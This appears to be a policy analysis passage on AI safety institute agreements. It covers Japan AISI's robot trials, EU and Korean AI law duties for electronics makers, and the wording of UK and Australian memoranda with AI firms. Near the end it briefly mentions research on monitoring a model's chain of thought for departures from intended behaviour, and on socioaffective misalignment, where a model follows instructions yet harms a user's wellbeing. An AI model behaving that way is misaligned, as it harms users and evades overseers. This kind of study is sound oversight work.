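Japan's electronics makers work with Japan AISI through groups. On 26 June 2025, about three weeks after LG signed in Seoul, the institute concluded an MoU with the Robot Revolution & Industrial IoT Initiative, an industry council. The MoU sets out how a working group from each side would operate jointly. The members include Panasonic, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, Fujitsu, Seiko Epson and the component maker Murata, and a state research institute, AIST, leads the work. These companies did not need their own agreements with Japan AISI to take part.

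The group has tested real robots. 中坊 (2026), in *JAI-Trust ロボティクス分野の取り組み*, describes two trials. In one, a robot took a drink order, collected the drink from a café and delivered it to a meeting room, while assessors watched and noted what could go wrong. The group then compared these notes with its draft safety criteria and found that the draft was thin in three areas:

- unusual situations, such as delivering to the wrong meeting or failing to get help with a door
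- changes in the surroundings, such as a collision because the robot's map no longer matches the building
- people's reactions, such as irritation, distrust, or a fall after being startled

The other trial used two small delivery robots, Panasonic's Hakobo and AIST's hacobie, on a route through and between buildings in Tokyo. A remote operator supervised them. The group planned obstacles including traffic cones, people blocking the path, and a person walking slowly ahead so that the robot's safety margin shrank without anyone noticing. Assessors looked at whether bystanders could predict the robot's next move and whether the operator got enough warning to step in. When cones blocked the way, hacobie steered round them by itself, while Hakobo stopped and alerted the operator, who drove it round. The group saw no particular difference between the two and nothing that felt wrong about either.

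Outsiders can learn which product was tested, what task it performed, and what happened at the cones, which is more than LG has reported from its memorandum. However, the trial is weak evidence that Hakobo is safe, because Panasonic cooperated in it and belongs to the group that ran it, and the presentation reports no pass mark or failure rate. The trial's main purpose was to find out whether the criteria worked, and it seems to have been reasonably good for that.

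The criteria appear in the group's *AI ロボティクスに関するセーフティ評価観点ガイド* (2026), a robot safety guide published on 23 July. It is for companies that develop, supply or operate robots, including those that did not join the group. The guide covers physical harm as well as psychological and social harm, such as a robot whose manner intimidates a customer. It doesn't guarantee that any robot is safe or legal, and companies still have to do their own risk assessments. Full reports on the two trials were still to come. The group planned more trials for 2026, paid for mainly by the institute, including longer runs on public roads to find risks that a short run would miss.

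Makers also help the institute test its software. In September 2025 Japan AISI released a free tool for evaluating AI systems, and the next month it set up a task force of companies, including NEC, Fujitsu, NTT and Microsoft, to try it. According to Japan AISI's *AI Safety Evaluation Environment Task Force Study Report (FY2025 Edition) Summary* (2026), the companies' complaints included a shortage of ready-made test sets for different uses. They also wanted clearer thresholds, because staff hesitate to approve a product without a pass mark. Experts the task force consulted suggested that companies should be able to use the results as evidence that they had taken reasonable care. This would give companies a practical reason to run the tests, but also to choose easy ones.

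### How unusual the LG agreement is

LG Electronics is the only consumer electronics maker known to have signed its own memorandum with an AI safety institute. No such agreement is known for Samsung, Sony, Panasonic or Xiaomi, although one announced only in Korean, Japanese or Chinese could easily have gone unnoticed abroad. Samsung has signed public AI safety pledges, but those are not agreements with an institute.

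In September 2024, Sony Research (2024) announced an MoU with AI Singapore, which is not a safety institute, although its abbreviation, AISG, looks much like that of one. The two agreed to work on language models for South-East Asia, which AI Singapore helps to build. The agreement is about how well the models handle the region's languages, starting with Tamil.

| Partner and date | State body | Main subject | Testing announced |
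|---|---|---|---|
| Korean consortium, November 2024 | Korea AISI | Research, policy and evaluation | No named model or product |
| LG Electronics, June 2025 | Korea AISI | Responding to AI regulation abroad | None |
| Japanese robot industry council, June 2025 | Japan AISI | Safety evaluation of AI robots | Trials of a café robot and two delivery robots |
| Anthropic, October 2025 | Japan AISI | Evaluation methods | None |
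| OpenAI, May 2026 | Japan AISI | Evaluation methods and cybersecurity | None |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | Korea AISI | Evaluation methods and Korean-language tests | None until the parties agree on tasks |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | South Korea's science ministry | Evaluation of models and agents, cyber threats | Korean-language evaluation, with no named model or date |

The agreements with AI developers focus on testing models, while LG's focuses on meeting foreign rules. This is partly because OpenAI and Anthropic own the models the institutes want to understand, whereas a product maker often buys its model from another company.

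But the Japanese robot trials suggest that a product maker can get more than regulatory advice. Panasonic also uses Claude in some of its consumer applications, according to Anthropic. Japan AISI could learn something about those applications by testing Claude, but not how they behave with Panasonic's own instructions, data and controls. Only Panasonic can provide the finished applications for testing. Similarly, only LG can provide a washing machine with LG's software in it, and the Korea AISI could have asked for one.

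## What the law already requires of an electronics maker in the EU and South Korea

The EU AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act bind LG with or without a memorandum, though LG hoped that its memorandum would help it respond to the EU law. The EU law applies to any firm that sells an AI system in the EU, wherever the firm has its headquarters. The Korean law also applies to foreign firms, according to *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), an overview by the law firm Cooley. The United States has no comparable federal law, although members of Congress have proposed several.

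Both laws impose light duties for most ordinary appliances. A few functions trigger heavy duties, so a maker has to check each product function by function.

### How a product becomes high-risk in the EU

Of the AI systems a company may lawfully sell, high-risk systems carry the Act's heaviest duties. According to the European Commission's online copy of *Article 6*, a system can qualify as high-risk through existing product safety law or through a list of uses.

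Under product safety law, a system must meet two conditions to be high-risk. First, it must be a safety component of a product regulated by certain EU laws, or be such a product itself. These laws cover toys, lifts, radio equipment and gas appliances, among other things. Second, the product must need a conformity assessment by an outside body. This assessment checks, before sale, that a product meets legal requirements, and for many products the maker may do it alone.

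A safety component is one that is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, narrowed this definition. Under its official text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), AI that serves only convenience, performance or user assistance is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

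Two heating systems in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) show what counts as a safety component. The first adjusts combustion in a household gas appliance. If its failure could cause a fire or a build-up of carbon monoxide, it is a safety component, even though the maker only wanted to save energy. The second learns when a family is at home and plans the heating around that. It is not a safety component because its failure means a cold room or a higher bill. The Commission expects most AI in washing machines, refrigerators, air purifiers and televisions to be equally harmless, but it mentions smart door locks and child locks as possible exceptions.

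The condition about outside assessment excludes more products. Some laws, including the one on toys, let a maker check certain products itself only if it follows harmonised standards (European technical standards referenced in the EU's Official Journal). The Commission treats these products as if they needed an outside check, so a maker can't take one out of the high-risk category by following the standards. But the law on radio equipment lets makers assess safety themselves even if they don't follow harmonised standards. Under the Omnibus, outside checks required only for reasons other than health and safety, such as radio interference, also don't count. These rules probably keep most Wi-Fi appliances out of the high-risk category, even those with a safety component.

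The Act required the European Commission to publish guidelines on classifying high-risk AI systems by 2 February 2026. The Commission published only a draft, on 19 May. It took comments until 23 July, according to its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. The draft slightly predates the Omnibus, but its definition of "safety function" is very close to the one that became law.

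Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, most of which, such as policing, border control and hiring, have little to do with home electronics. The important one for a product maker is biometrics, because it includes emotion recognition. The Act defines this as inferring people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as their face, voice or heart rate. In the draft's section on listed uses, the European Commission classifies a smartwatch that monitors its wearer's mood as high-risk, even if only the wearer sees the result. The Commission also classifies as high-risk a system that analyses players' faces to find out which parts of a video game frustrate them.

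Some similar functions fall outside the definition of emotion recognition. Pain and fatigue are physical states, so a car that detects a drowsy driver isn't recognising emotions. A camera that counts smiles is also excluded, unless someone uses the count to infer how the person feels. The Commission also excludes age estimation from the related category of biometric categorisation.

A provider can claim an exemption if a listed system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider has to document its reasoning and register the system. Systems that profile people never qualify, and a feature that tracks someone's moods in order to respond to them probably counts as profiling.

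### Machinery and the new dates

The Omnibus removed machinery from the products to which the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply directly. AI in a machine can still be high-risk, but the requirements will come through the EU's Machinery Regulation. The Commission must add them to that regulation, with a level of protection consistent with the AI Act, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. A manufacturer will in principle need one conformity assessment instead of two, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* by EUROGIP, a French occupational risk body.

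The AI Act still applies directly to toys, lifts, radio equipment and gas appliances. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which of the Act's duties it can limit for these products because their own laws already give at least equal protection. A maker planning a gas appliance for 2028 therefore doesn't yet know exactly which duties will apply.

The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties. For listed uses, such as emotion recognition, they now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. For regulated products, they apply from 2 August 2028, a year late. The stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

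If a maker has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. This gives companies a reason to launch early. The advantage is smaller for products that receive frequent software updates, since any update could count as a significant change.

### What the maker has to do, and what happens if it doesn't

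The main duties fall on the "provider". This includes a company that has an AI system developed by someone else and sells it under its own name, so an electronics maker can't avoid the role by buying the AI in. For a high-risk system, the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires the provider to:

- identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life
- train and test it on data that meet quality criteria
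- write technical documentation, make the system keep logs, and supply instructions
- design it so that a person can oversee it
- make it accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose
- run a quality management system
- complete the conformity assessment before sale
- monitor the system after sale and report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days

A maker that buys an AI model from a supplier may lack the information it needs to meet some of these requirements, so the Act requires it to have a written agreement with the supplier specifying the information and technical access it will get. Under the Omnibus, failing to do this can lead to a fine.

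Separate transparency rules, which took effect on 2 August 2026, apply to many systems that aren't high-risk. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains them. Providers must design AI systems that converse with people so that users know from the start that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Providers must also add machine-readable marks to generated audio, images, video and text. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking rule.

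Violations of the transparency rules and of most high-risk duties carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum is €1.5 billion. The maximum fine for prohibited practices, such as emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, is €35 million or 7% of turnover, again whichever is higher. National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement, and they can take a product off the market.

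The Act answers all five questions that LG's announcement left mostly open, but its answer on who checks the product is weaker than it looks. Makers often check their own products before sale, and an authority may examine a product only later, perhaps after a complaint or an accident.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

The Korean law took effect on 22 January 2026, together with its enforcement decree. According to the Korean law firm Shin & Kim, the law covers companies that develop AI or offer products and services based on it, and deals with high-impact, generative and high-performance AI. A system can belong to more than one of these categories.

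In South Korean law, high-impact AI means AI that could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in certain fields, including energy, drinking water, healthcare, transport, hiring and lending. Household appliances aren't among these fields. The category roughly corresponds to the uses the EU lists as high-risk. A company has to check in advance whether its system is high-impact, and it can ask the science ministry to confirm the answer. If it is, the company must manage the system's risks, be able to explain its results, protect users, provide human oversight and keep records. The company must also try to assess the system's effect on basic rights, though the law doesn't require it to complete the assessment.

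In South Korea, the main duty for generative AI is disclosure. Companies must tell users in advance that a product uses high-impact or generative AI. They must also clearly label generated content that people could mistake for reality, according to Ynetnews' *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI*. Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI framework act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content* reports that the decree allows more flexible labelling while content stays inside the service that made it than once a user takes it elsewhere.

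The duties for high-performance AI apply to very large models. AlgeriaTech, a news site, gives the threshold as 10^26 computing operations. The developer of such a model must identify and reduce risks throughout the model's life, and have a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. An electronics maker that runs a small model in a television, or buys access to someone else's large model, normally has none of these duties.

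South Korea's penalties are far smaller than the EU's. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,400) for violations such as failing to label generated content or ignoring a corrective order. A large manufacturer would probably worry more about the order and the publicity than the fine.

Even these fines are on hold, because the government promised a grace period of at least a year for fines and fact-finding investigations, as Yoo (2026) reported in *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law*. AlgeriaTech writes that only the fines are suspended and that investigations continue, but Shin & Kim's account agrees with Yoo's. The duties themselves have applied since January 2026. IAPP's *South Korea’s AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, a critical article from an association of privacy professionals, predicts that the grace period will last several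 years. It quotes ministry documents that describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium".

Article 12 of the law gives the Korea AISI its legal basis. It lets the science minister run an AI safety research institute, without requiring one, and lets the government fund it. The institute's tasks are to:

- define and analyse safety risks
- study safety policy
- research evaluation criteria and methods
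- research safety technology and standards
- cooperate with bodies abroad
- support the safety of high-performance AI

Most of these tasks fit an agreement with LG well enough. But the only one that helps companies with a specific legal duty concerns very large models, so it wouldn't normally cover a washing machine or a robot. None of the tasks lets the institute license, fine or exempt anyone. The ministry holds the power to investigate and issue orders.

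### A home robot under both laws

Suppose a company puts a new home robot on sale in the EU and South Korea in March 2028. The robot steers with a camera, answers questions through a generative voice assistant, and guesses its owner's mood from their face and voice to choose a suitable tone.

| Function | EU AI Act | South Korea's AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|
| Camera that stops the robot before it hits someone | A safety component. Whether it is high-risk depends on which product law covers the robot. Even if it is, the duties start in August 2028, after the launch, and may not apply until the design changes significantly. | Probably not high-impact |
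| Voice assistant | Not high-risk. The maker must disclose that it is AI and mark generated content from the first sale. | Generative AI. The maker must give advance notice and label its output from the first sale. |
| Guessing moods from face and voice | High-risk. All the provider's duties apply from the first sale. | Probably not high-impact |

The camera is the hardest to classify. Stopping for a toddler is clearly a safety function, so the camera's classification depends on whether the robot needs an outside assessment. If the robot counts as radio equipment, it probably doesn't need one, and the camera isn't high-risk. If the robot counts as machinery, the camera could be high-risk, and its duties would come through the Machinery Regulation. That regulation excludes household appliances that the rules on electrical or radio equipment already cover, but a humanoid that carries laundry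 upstairs may not count as a household appliance. The robot would already be on sale when the duties for regulated products begin in August 2028, so the AI Act's rule for older models would let the company keep selling it unchanged. The machinery requirements may not treat older models the same way. The company still needs to know the camera's classification early, because a significant redesign would trigger the duties, and adding logs and human oversight to a finished robot would be expensive. Ordinary product safety law applies in either case, so the robot must not injure people even if its AI isn't high-risk.

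If the camera also recognises faces, the company has to work out whether this counts as remote biometric identification, which is on the list of high-risk uses too.

The robot's voice assistant is easier to bring into compliance. The company could have the robot introduce itself as an AI in one sentence the first time it speaks to someone. The European Commission wants a strict reading of the exception for obvious cases, so the company may not be able to skip this by arguing that nobody could mistake a talking robot for a human. The robot's generated speech also seems to need a machine-readable mark. In South Korea, a notice on the box or the setup screen and a label on realistic images or recordings would probably cover most of the duties.

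A feature that guesses users' moods would create by far the most compliance work in the EU. The company would have to show, for example, that the feature is accurate enough for the people who will use it. That could be difficult, because the Commission has serious doubts about the science. It points out that people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even one person doesn't express them consistently.

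Biometric systems are also the only listed uses for which the Act can require an outside assessor. The company can assess the feature itself if it has followed harmonised standards, but these are running late. Under the Omnibus, a listed system that also comes under a product law, such as the one on radio equipment, follows that law's procedure. Lawyers may well disagree about whether this applies to a mood feature in a Wi-Fi robot.

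The company could avoid all this in two simple ways, neither of which would necessarily make the robot better for its owner. It could have the robot guess moods only from the words people use. Words alone aren't biometric data, and the Commission confirms that language-based AI companions aren't high-risk as such. Or it could start selling the robot in November 2027, shortly before the duties begin, without changing its design.

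The rules also leave a gap for visitors. The Act requires the "deployer", meaning whoever uses the system in a professional capacity, to tell people about emotion recognition. A family at home isn't a deployer, so it has no duty under the Act to tell guests that the robot is reading their faces. The maker has that duty only if it counts as a deployer itself, perhaps because it runs the service from its own servers. Data protection law may fill part of the gap. A maker could fill it more simply by having the robot show a light while it reads faces, and a memorandum could include this as a specific promise that goes beyond the law.

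### What an institute can add

An institute could save a company time on several questions the robot raises. One is whether the robot is recognising an emotion when it hears a raised voice and turns down its music. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, detecting a raised voice isn't emotion recognition, but concluding that the speaker is angry is. An engineer could easily build a system that infers anger while intending only to detect volume. The Korea AISI could ask its European counterparts about such a case. The draft guidelines were open for comment for two months, and a joint submission on home robots would have been a natural task for LG and the institute.

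Standards matter more than informal answers in the long run. A product that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. European standards bodies write these standards, so a Korean institute can influence them at most indirectly, for instance through international standards that Europe sometimes adopts. But the institute can tell a company early what the drafts contain and provide evidence about products the drafters haven't considered.

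The institute's most valuable contribution would probably be test methods. To document the accuracy of a mood feature, a company needs a test that includes people of different ages and cultures and an agreed way of establishing what they really felt. The institute could design this test and run it on the robot, and LG's competitors could use it too. The test would improve the product as well as its documentation, and designing it fits the institute's legal task of researching evaluation methods.

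An institute can't give a company immunity. If the robot breaks EU law, a market surveillance authority in Germany can act against the company, whatever the Korea AISI told it. The authority might treat the company's cooperation as a sign of good faith when it sets the fine, but it doesn't have to.

A presumption of conformity comes from harmonised standards or from common specifications, which the Commission can adopt as a substitute. The institute's approval cannot create one. According to the Omnibus, the EU's own codes of practice don't either, even though the Commission assesses whether they are adequate. The company could include a favourable test report from Seoul in its technical documentation as evidence, but a European assessor could still reject it.

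The closest thing to immunity in the EU is a regulatory sandbox, where companies test new systems under the supervision of European authorities. Each member state must have at least one running by 2 August 2027. A company that keeps to the agreed plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith cannot be fined under the Act during the test. A company that wants legal certainty about a home robot in Europe would benefit more from applying to a sandbox than from an MoU with any safety institute.

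In South Korea, the ministry decides whether a system is high-impact, so the institute can't give a final answer there either. A company with a simple question can contact the government's support desk for the new law without an MoU.

### Influence on the rules

A company that helps interpret a rule may also want to weaken it. Critics of arrangements like LG's worry that regular private contact lets a large manufacturer present its commercial preferences as technical advice, and that a small institute with few other sources of product knowledge may pass them on to ministers. LG is already asking for more flexible rules through its appliance alliance.

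Both laws became less strict after officials consulted companies and others. The Omnibus cites stakeholder consultations as one reason for easing the AI Act. For example, companies originally had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, meaning an understanding of the AI they work with, but now they only have to take measures to support it. The preamble attributes this change to "experience shared by stakeholders" and the burden on smaller firms. The IAPP article complains that South Korea's ministry used the decree to delay the law's consequences and narrow its reach.

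This doesn't show that safety institutes had any part in the changes, or that the changes were wrong, since a vague duty can be expensive to meet without protecting anyone. The recitals also don't distinguish manufacturers' requests from those of hospitals, small firms or consumer groups. Companies also have many other ways to lobby. For example, *Transparency Obligations for All AI Systems* (Barata Mir, 2025), a paper on a technology industry association's website, makes suggestions for the EU's code on marking AI content, particularly on simplifying the rules. Because the paper is public, anyone can challenge its suggestions.

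The usual reply to the critics is that rule-makers need technical knowledge that only industry has. I think the gas appliance example supports this. Whether the AI is a safety component depends on whether a separate part shuts off the gas when the AI fails, and the manufacturer's engineers know that best.

The same engineers would know whether a stop command would still work if the software crashed. Officials who wrote the rules without consulting those engineers would probably regulate some harmless products and miss some dangerous ones.

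An institute that needs a company's knowledge doesn't have to keep their conversations private. It could publish a short note of what each company asked for and what the institute advised the ministry, leaving out trade secrets. It could also put the same questions to competitors, repair technicians and consumer groups. LG and the Korea AISI announced no such arrangement.

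## The published British and Australian memoranda, clause by clause

Britain and Australia publish the full text of their memoranda with AI companies, so outsiders can examine the wording, as they can't with LG's. Four of these texts involve developers of leading AI models:

- February 2025: DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025)
- July 2025: DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025)
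- December 2025: DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025)
- April 2026: a memorandum with Anthropic from the Australian Government (2026)

DSIT is the British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The companies are AI developers, and ministers, rather than the head of a safety institute, signed for the governments. The texts are therefore good evidence of how officials draft such agreements, but we can't infer from them what LG Electronics and the Korea AISI signed.

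By June 2026 the two governments had published at least six other memoranda. Australia's was with Microsoft. Britain's were with the AI developer Cohere, the voice company ElevenLabs, the network equipment maker Cisco, the chipmaker NVIDIA (DSIT, *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and NVIDIA on AI*, 2025) and the video company Synthesia (DSIT, *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Synthesia on AI opportunities*, 2026).

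All four main titles mention opportunities, whereas LG's mentions regulation. The two governments mostly wanted investment and better public services, and safety was one part of a larger package.

### What the four texts cover

| Clause | Anthropic, UK | OpenAI, UK | Google DeepMind, UK | Anthropic, Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Continue existing research with UK AISI | Possibly explore joint research | Joint research with UK AISI | Explore research with universities |
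| Technical information exchange | None | Possibly a new sharing programme | More exchange on capabilities, risks and economic effects | Exchanges with Australia's AI Safety Institute |
| Model access for the institute | None | None | Priority technical access | None |
| Public services | Explore tools for finding government information online | Look for uses across government, possibly including justice and defence | Explore a "Gemini for Government" offer and a Gemini for English schools | Explore help with the public service's AI plan |
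| Infrastructure | Explore securing supply chains | Look for ways to deliver the government's plans | Support automated laboratories | Follow the government's expectations for data centres |
| Economic data | Anthropic's Economic Index | None | Part of the information exchange | Anthropic's Economic Index, for four sectors |

Only Google DeepMind's memorandum promises UK AISI access to its models. But Stan (2026) reports in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the leading laboratories already let the institute test models before release, and that it ran some of those tests jointly with its American counterpart. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit its pre-deployment evaluations with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. The Anthropic and OpenAI memoranda omit this access, which was probably the two firms' most useful contribution to the institute.

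The Economic Index is Anthropic's estimate of how people use AI across the economy. Meyer explains that it draws on anonymised conversations with Claude. Australia wants to use it for natural resources, agriculture, healthcare and financial services. A government can't easily collect such data itself, but people who use Claude may not be typical of workers in those sectors.

The easiest promise to check in the Australian text concerns data centres. Anthropic "will align" its Australian operations with expectations the government published on 23 March, nine days before the signing. An outsider can compare those expectations with what Anthropic builds. The text cites no comparable document for safety.

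### How much of each text concerns safety

Safety and security take up about 12% of the words in Britain's memorandum with Anthropic, 16% in the one with OpenAI and 24% in the one with Google DeepMind. They take up about 12% of Australia's memorandum with Anthropic. These counts leave out headings, closing terms and signatures, and give a rough idea of the balance in each memorandum.

Some of these percentages overstate how much of the text is about safety. Google DeepMind's security section also covers the economic effects of AI and help with the government's own cyber defences. The safety section of the Australian text includes a promise by Anthropic to look for ways to expand its presence in the country, which is as much about business as safety.

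Word counts are also a poor measure of effort, since one sentence could commit a company to months of testing. In Britain's memorandum with Anthropic, the only safety commitment is one sentence in which the parties agree to continue their existing research. That research could easily be worth more than everything in the paragraphs on public services, but a reader couldn't tell from the memorandum alone.

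Roughly a quarter of the Australian Government's (2026) memorandum with Microsoft, published on 23 April 2026, is about safety and security. Microsoft intends to work with Australia's institute on overreliance on AI and emotional dependency, including in companion chatbots, and on better protection for young users. Consumer electronics raise some of the same risks. A family might well become attached to a home robot, and its maker would be the first to see signs of this.

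### What the verbs commit a company to

OpenAI and the British government "will collaborate" to understand and reduce security risks. This work "may include" safety research, safeguards to protect the public, and a new programme for sharing technical information. OpenAI could do none of these things and still keep to the text, provided it collaborated in some other way.

Google DeepMind committed itself to more. It agreed to joint research with UK AISI, "with Google DeepMind providing AISI with priority technical access to its frontier models". That wording does not include "may" or "explore", though elsewhere the company said only that it "may offer" engineering help to government departments.

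In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Cohere on AI opportunities* (2025), Cohere's work on security "may include exploring" research with UK AISI, which hedges the promise twice. But Cohere "will provide" its latest models to researchers on two government fellowship programmes, so it was evidently willing to make a firm promise about access to its models, though not to the safety institute.

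The Australian clause on technical exchanges with the safety institute takes its verb from an earlier line, in which the parties "intend to cooperate and align efforts" in various ways. Microsoft's later text is firmer, since Microsoft "will engage" in such exchanges. But its strongest wording is about data centres, where the company "commits to meeting" the government's expectations.

I think these differences matter even though nobody can enforce any of the texts, because the main sanction is reputation. A journalist can ask Google DeepMind whether UK AISI got priority access to its latest model, and a "no" would be embarrassing. OpenAI agreed only that it "may" do something, so nobody can accuse it of breaking a promise if it doesn't. Legal caution doesn't explain the difference, since both companies signed explicitly non-binding texts.

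A strong verb doesn't help much if the rest of the commitment is vague. Google DeepMind also "will deepen its work" with UK AISI, but one extra meeting a year could satisfy that clause.

### Three clauses and five questions

The table compares OpenAI's clause on sharing information, Google DeepMind's on model access, and Anthropic's on technical exchanges in Australia, using the same five questions for each.

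| Question | OpenAI, UK | Google DeepMind, UK | Anthropic, Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | OpenAI and the British government together | Google DeepMind | Both parties, with Australia's AI Safety Institute |
| What do they do? | Possibly develop a programme for sharing technical information | Give UK AISI priority technical access to frontier models | Hold exchanges to understand capabilities and risks |
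| By when? | No date | No date for any model, but the memorandum lasts 36 months | No date |
| Who checks? | Nobody named | Nobody named, but UK AISI would notice if access didn't come | Nobody named |
| What follows if it is not done? | Nothing stated | Nothing stated | Nothing stated |

Google DeepMind's clause is the best because it names one company and something that company has to provide, but its wording is still loose. "Priority" could mean that UK AISI gets a model before other governments, before paying customers, or only before the public. "Technical access" could mean a version without the usual safeguards, which testers need to find out the worst a model can do, or it could mean little more than a customer's account. A better clause would state which version the testers get and how many days before release they get it.

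The British government has shown that it can draft more precisely. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Cisco on AI opportunities* (2026) is also non-binding, but it specifies that Cisco plans to provide at least 60 work placements for university students over four years. Cisco also plans 300 shorter placements a year for school pupils. Each side appoints a liaison officer, and a joint group reviews progress on the placements and writes reports. A separate committee, which includes the local council, meets quarterly to review a project in the town of Barnsley.

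That answers four of the five questions, though Cisco helps check its own work. If Cisco falls short, the two sides can agree to change the plan, and neither can claim damages.

As a hardware company, Cisco is the closest of these partners to LG, but its memorandum has no section on AI safety. The safety clauses are vague by choice, or at least by habit. Research results are harder to count than work placements, but days of access to a model or hours spent testing a robot are just as easy to count as placements.

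### Access in September 2026

Two reports in September 2026 showed how little the British memoranda could do to secure access. On the 9th, Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that UK AISI had been left out of the pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model for the first time. On the 24th, news broke that the White House had asked American developers to let US agencies review new models first.

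It isn't entirely clear who made the decision about Mythos 5.1. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, wrote that Anthropic had declined to submit the model. But a senior US official told Politico that the rule applied to every new frontier model, and Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access. The company was most likely following the government's wishes.

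Anthropic didn't break its memorandum with Britain, because the text doesn't promise access. OpenAI's memorandum doesn't either. The reported request went to those two companies, so it didn't test Google DeepMind's clause. That clause would have given the British government a published promise to point to, but it would probably have been a weak defence. Google DeepMind's leadership is in London, but the party to the memorandum is Google LLC, of Mountain View, California, and a US company is unlikely to defy the White House over a non-binding text.

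The White House dropped its request in October, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The institute had been without Mythos 5.1 since at least 9 September, so the delay for that model was probably more than a month. On 12 October, the Cabinet Office announced in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, following work with developers and the US government, but didn't name the models.

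### The closing terms

Britain's memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI end with the same two sentences. The parties describe the text as voluntary and not legally binding, and say that it doesn't affect any binding agreements or future government procurement. The general terms in the Google DeepMind memorandum are longer than its section on security.

A non-binding clause protects both sides from a lawsuit when plans change. Australia's memorandum states that it "is not intended to have legal effect". Cisco and DSIT went further and ruled out damages if either drops any part of the plan. This is a sensible precaution against the sort of claim Korean courts have allowed when one side leads the other on and then withdraws.

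The phrase "without prejudice" to binding agreements protects contracts that the parties already have or may sign later. For example, if a developer and UK AISI have a confidentiality contract for model testing, neither could argue that the looser memorandum had replaced it.

The procurement terms protect the government against complaints from competitors that it chose a supplier without a fair contest. Google DeepMind's version also protects the company, because taking part will "neither advantage nor disadvantage" it in competitions for contracts. Both sides state that they do not intend to create a conflict of interest, which is weaker than a rule against one. A conflict could arise if Google's engineers helped a department decide what it needed and Google then bid to supply it. This is plausible because the same memorandum provides for engineering help and a possible Gemini offer.

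Australia ruled out preferential treatment in grants and regulatory decisions as well as procurement. Britain's memoranda with the three developers have no equivalent term for regulation. An agreement like LG's, which is mainly about responding to regulation, would need such a term more than the British or Australian memoranda do, because without it a company might hint to a regulator that its partnership with a state institute had earned it some leniency.

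Google DeepMind and DSIT also stated that their memorandum creates no financial commitments and no obligation to pursue a commercial deal. This protects the public budget and protects the company from expectations that it will invest a certain sum. But the memorandum also sets aside no money for joint research, so the work depends on what each side's managers can spare.

Under the data protection term, the parties will follow the UK's data protection rules, which merely repeats existing law. More usefully, they won't process personal data between them until they have a data sharing agreement. This protects the people whose data it is and stops staff from treating the signed memorandum as permission to send files. The condition would be essential for an electronics maker, whose most useful data may be recordings from people's living rooms.

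The Google DeepMind memorandum has a 36-month term, so it will expire around the end of 2028 unless the parties renew it. The fixed term prevents the agreement from remaining in force after both sides have forgotten it. It also gives them a natural occasion to ask what the agreement achieved, although the text doesn't require a review at any point. Britain's memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI have no end date.

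Australia's text allows the parties to make separate arrangements for particular projects. A company and an institute could therefore sign a contract for testing a product, with dates and a budget, without renegotiating the memorandum. In the Microsoft version, any such arrangement needs its own approvals and legal review, so that nobody can treat the minister's signature as approval of a later contract. Australia also remained free to make similar agreements with other companies, and it signed with Microsoft 22 days later.

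### The research memorandum between UK AISI and Google DeepMind

On the day DSIT published its agreement with Google DeepMind, the company and UK AISI announced another memorandum, which covers only research. This is the British agreement that most resembles LG's in form, because the partner is a safety institute.

AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes shared access to data and ideas, joint publications, and dedicated work between the two teams. One initial topic is monitoring a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering, for signs that the model's behaviour departs from what people want. The other is the effect of AI on economic activity and, in the long run, on jobs.

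The company's account is broader. Isaac and Larter (2025), in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, promise access to Google DeepMind's proprietary models as well as its data and ideas. They add a third topic, which they call socioaffective misalignment, where a model harms a person's wellbeing even though it follows instructions correctly. For example, a companion app could do what a lonely user asks and leave them lonelier.

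Neither announcement includes the memorandum's text, so it is hard to tell whether the institute agreed to the third topic. The topic may have been omitted because UK AISI had narrowed its focus to security earlier that year. But the institute still studies some social questions. According to DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and ElevenLabs on AI opportunities* (2026), UK AISI and ElevenLabs are running controlled studies of whether people can recognise AI-generated voices, and are also studying how a conversational agent's features affect the way users see their interactions with it. Both subjects would be relevant to an electronics firm that makes a talking television.

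For the economic research, Google DeepMind says the partners will simulate real tasks in different settings, experts will score and validate the tasks, and the researchers will then sort them by features such as complexity. The aim is to help predict which way the labour market will go.

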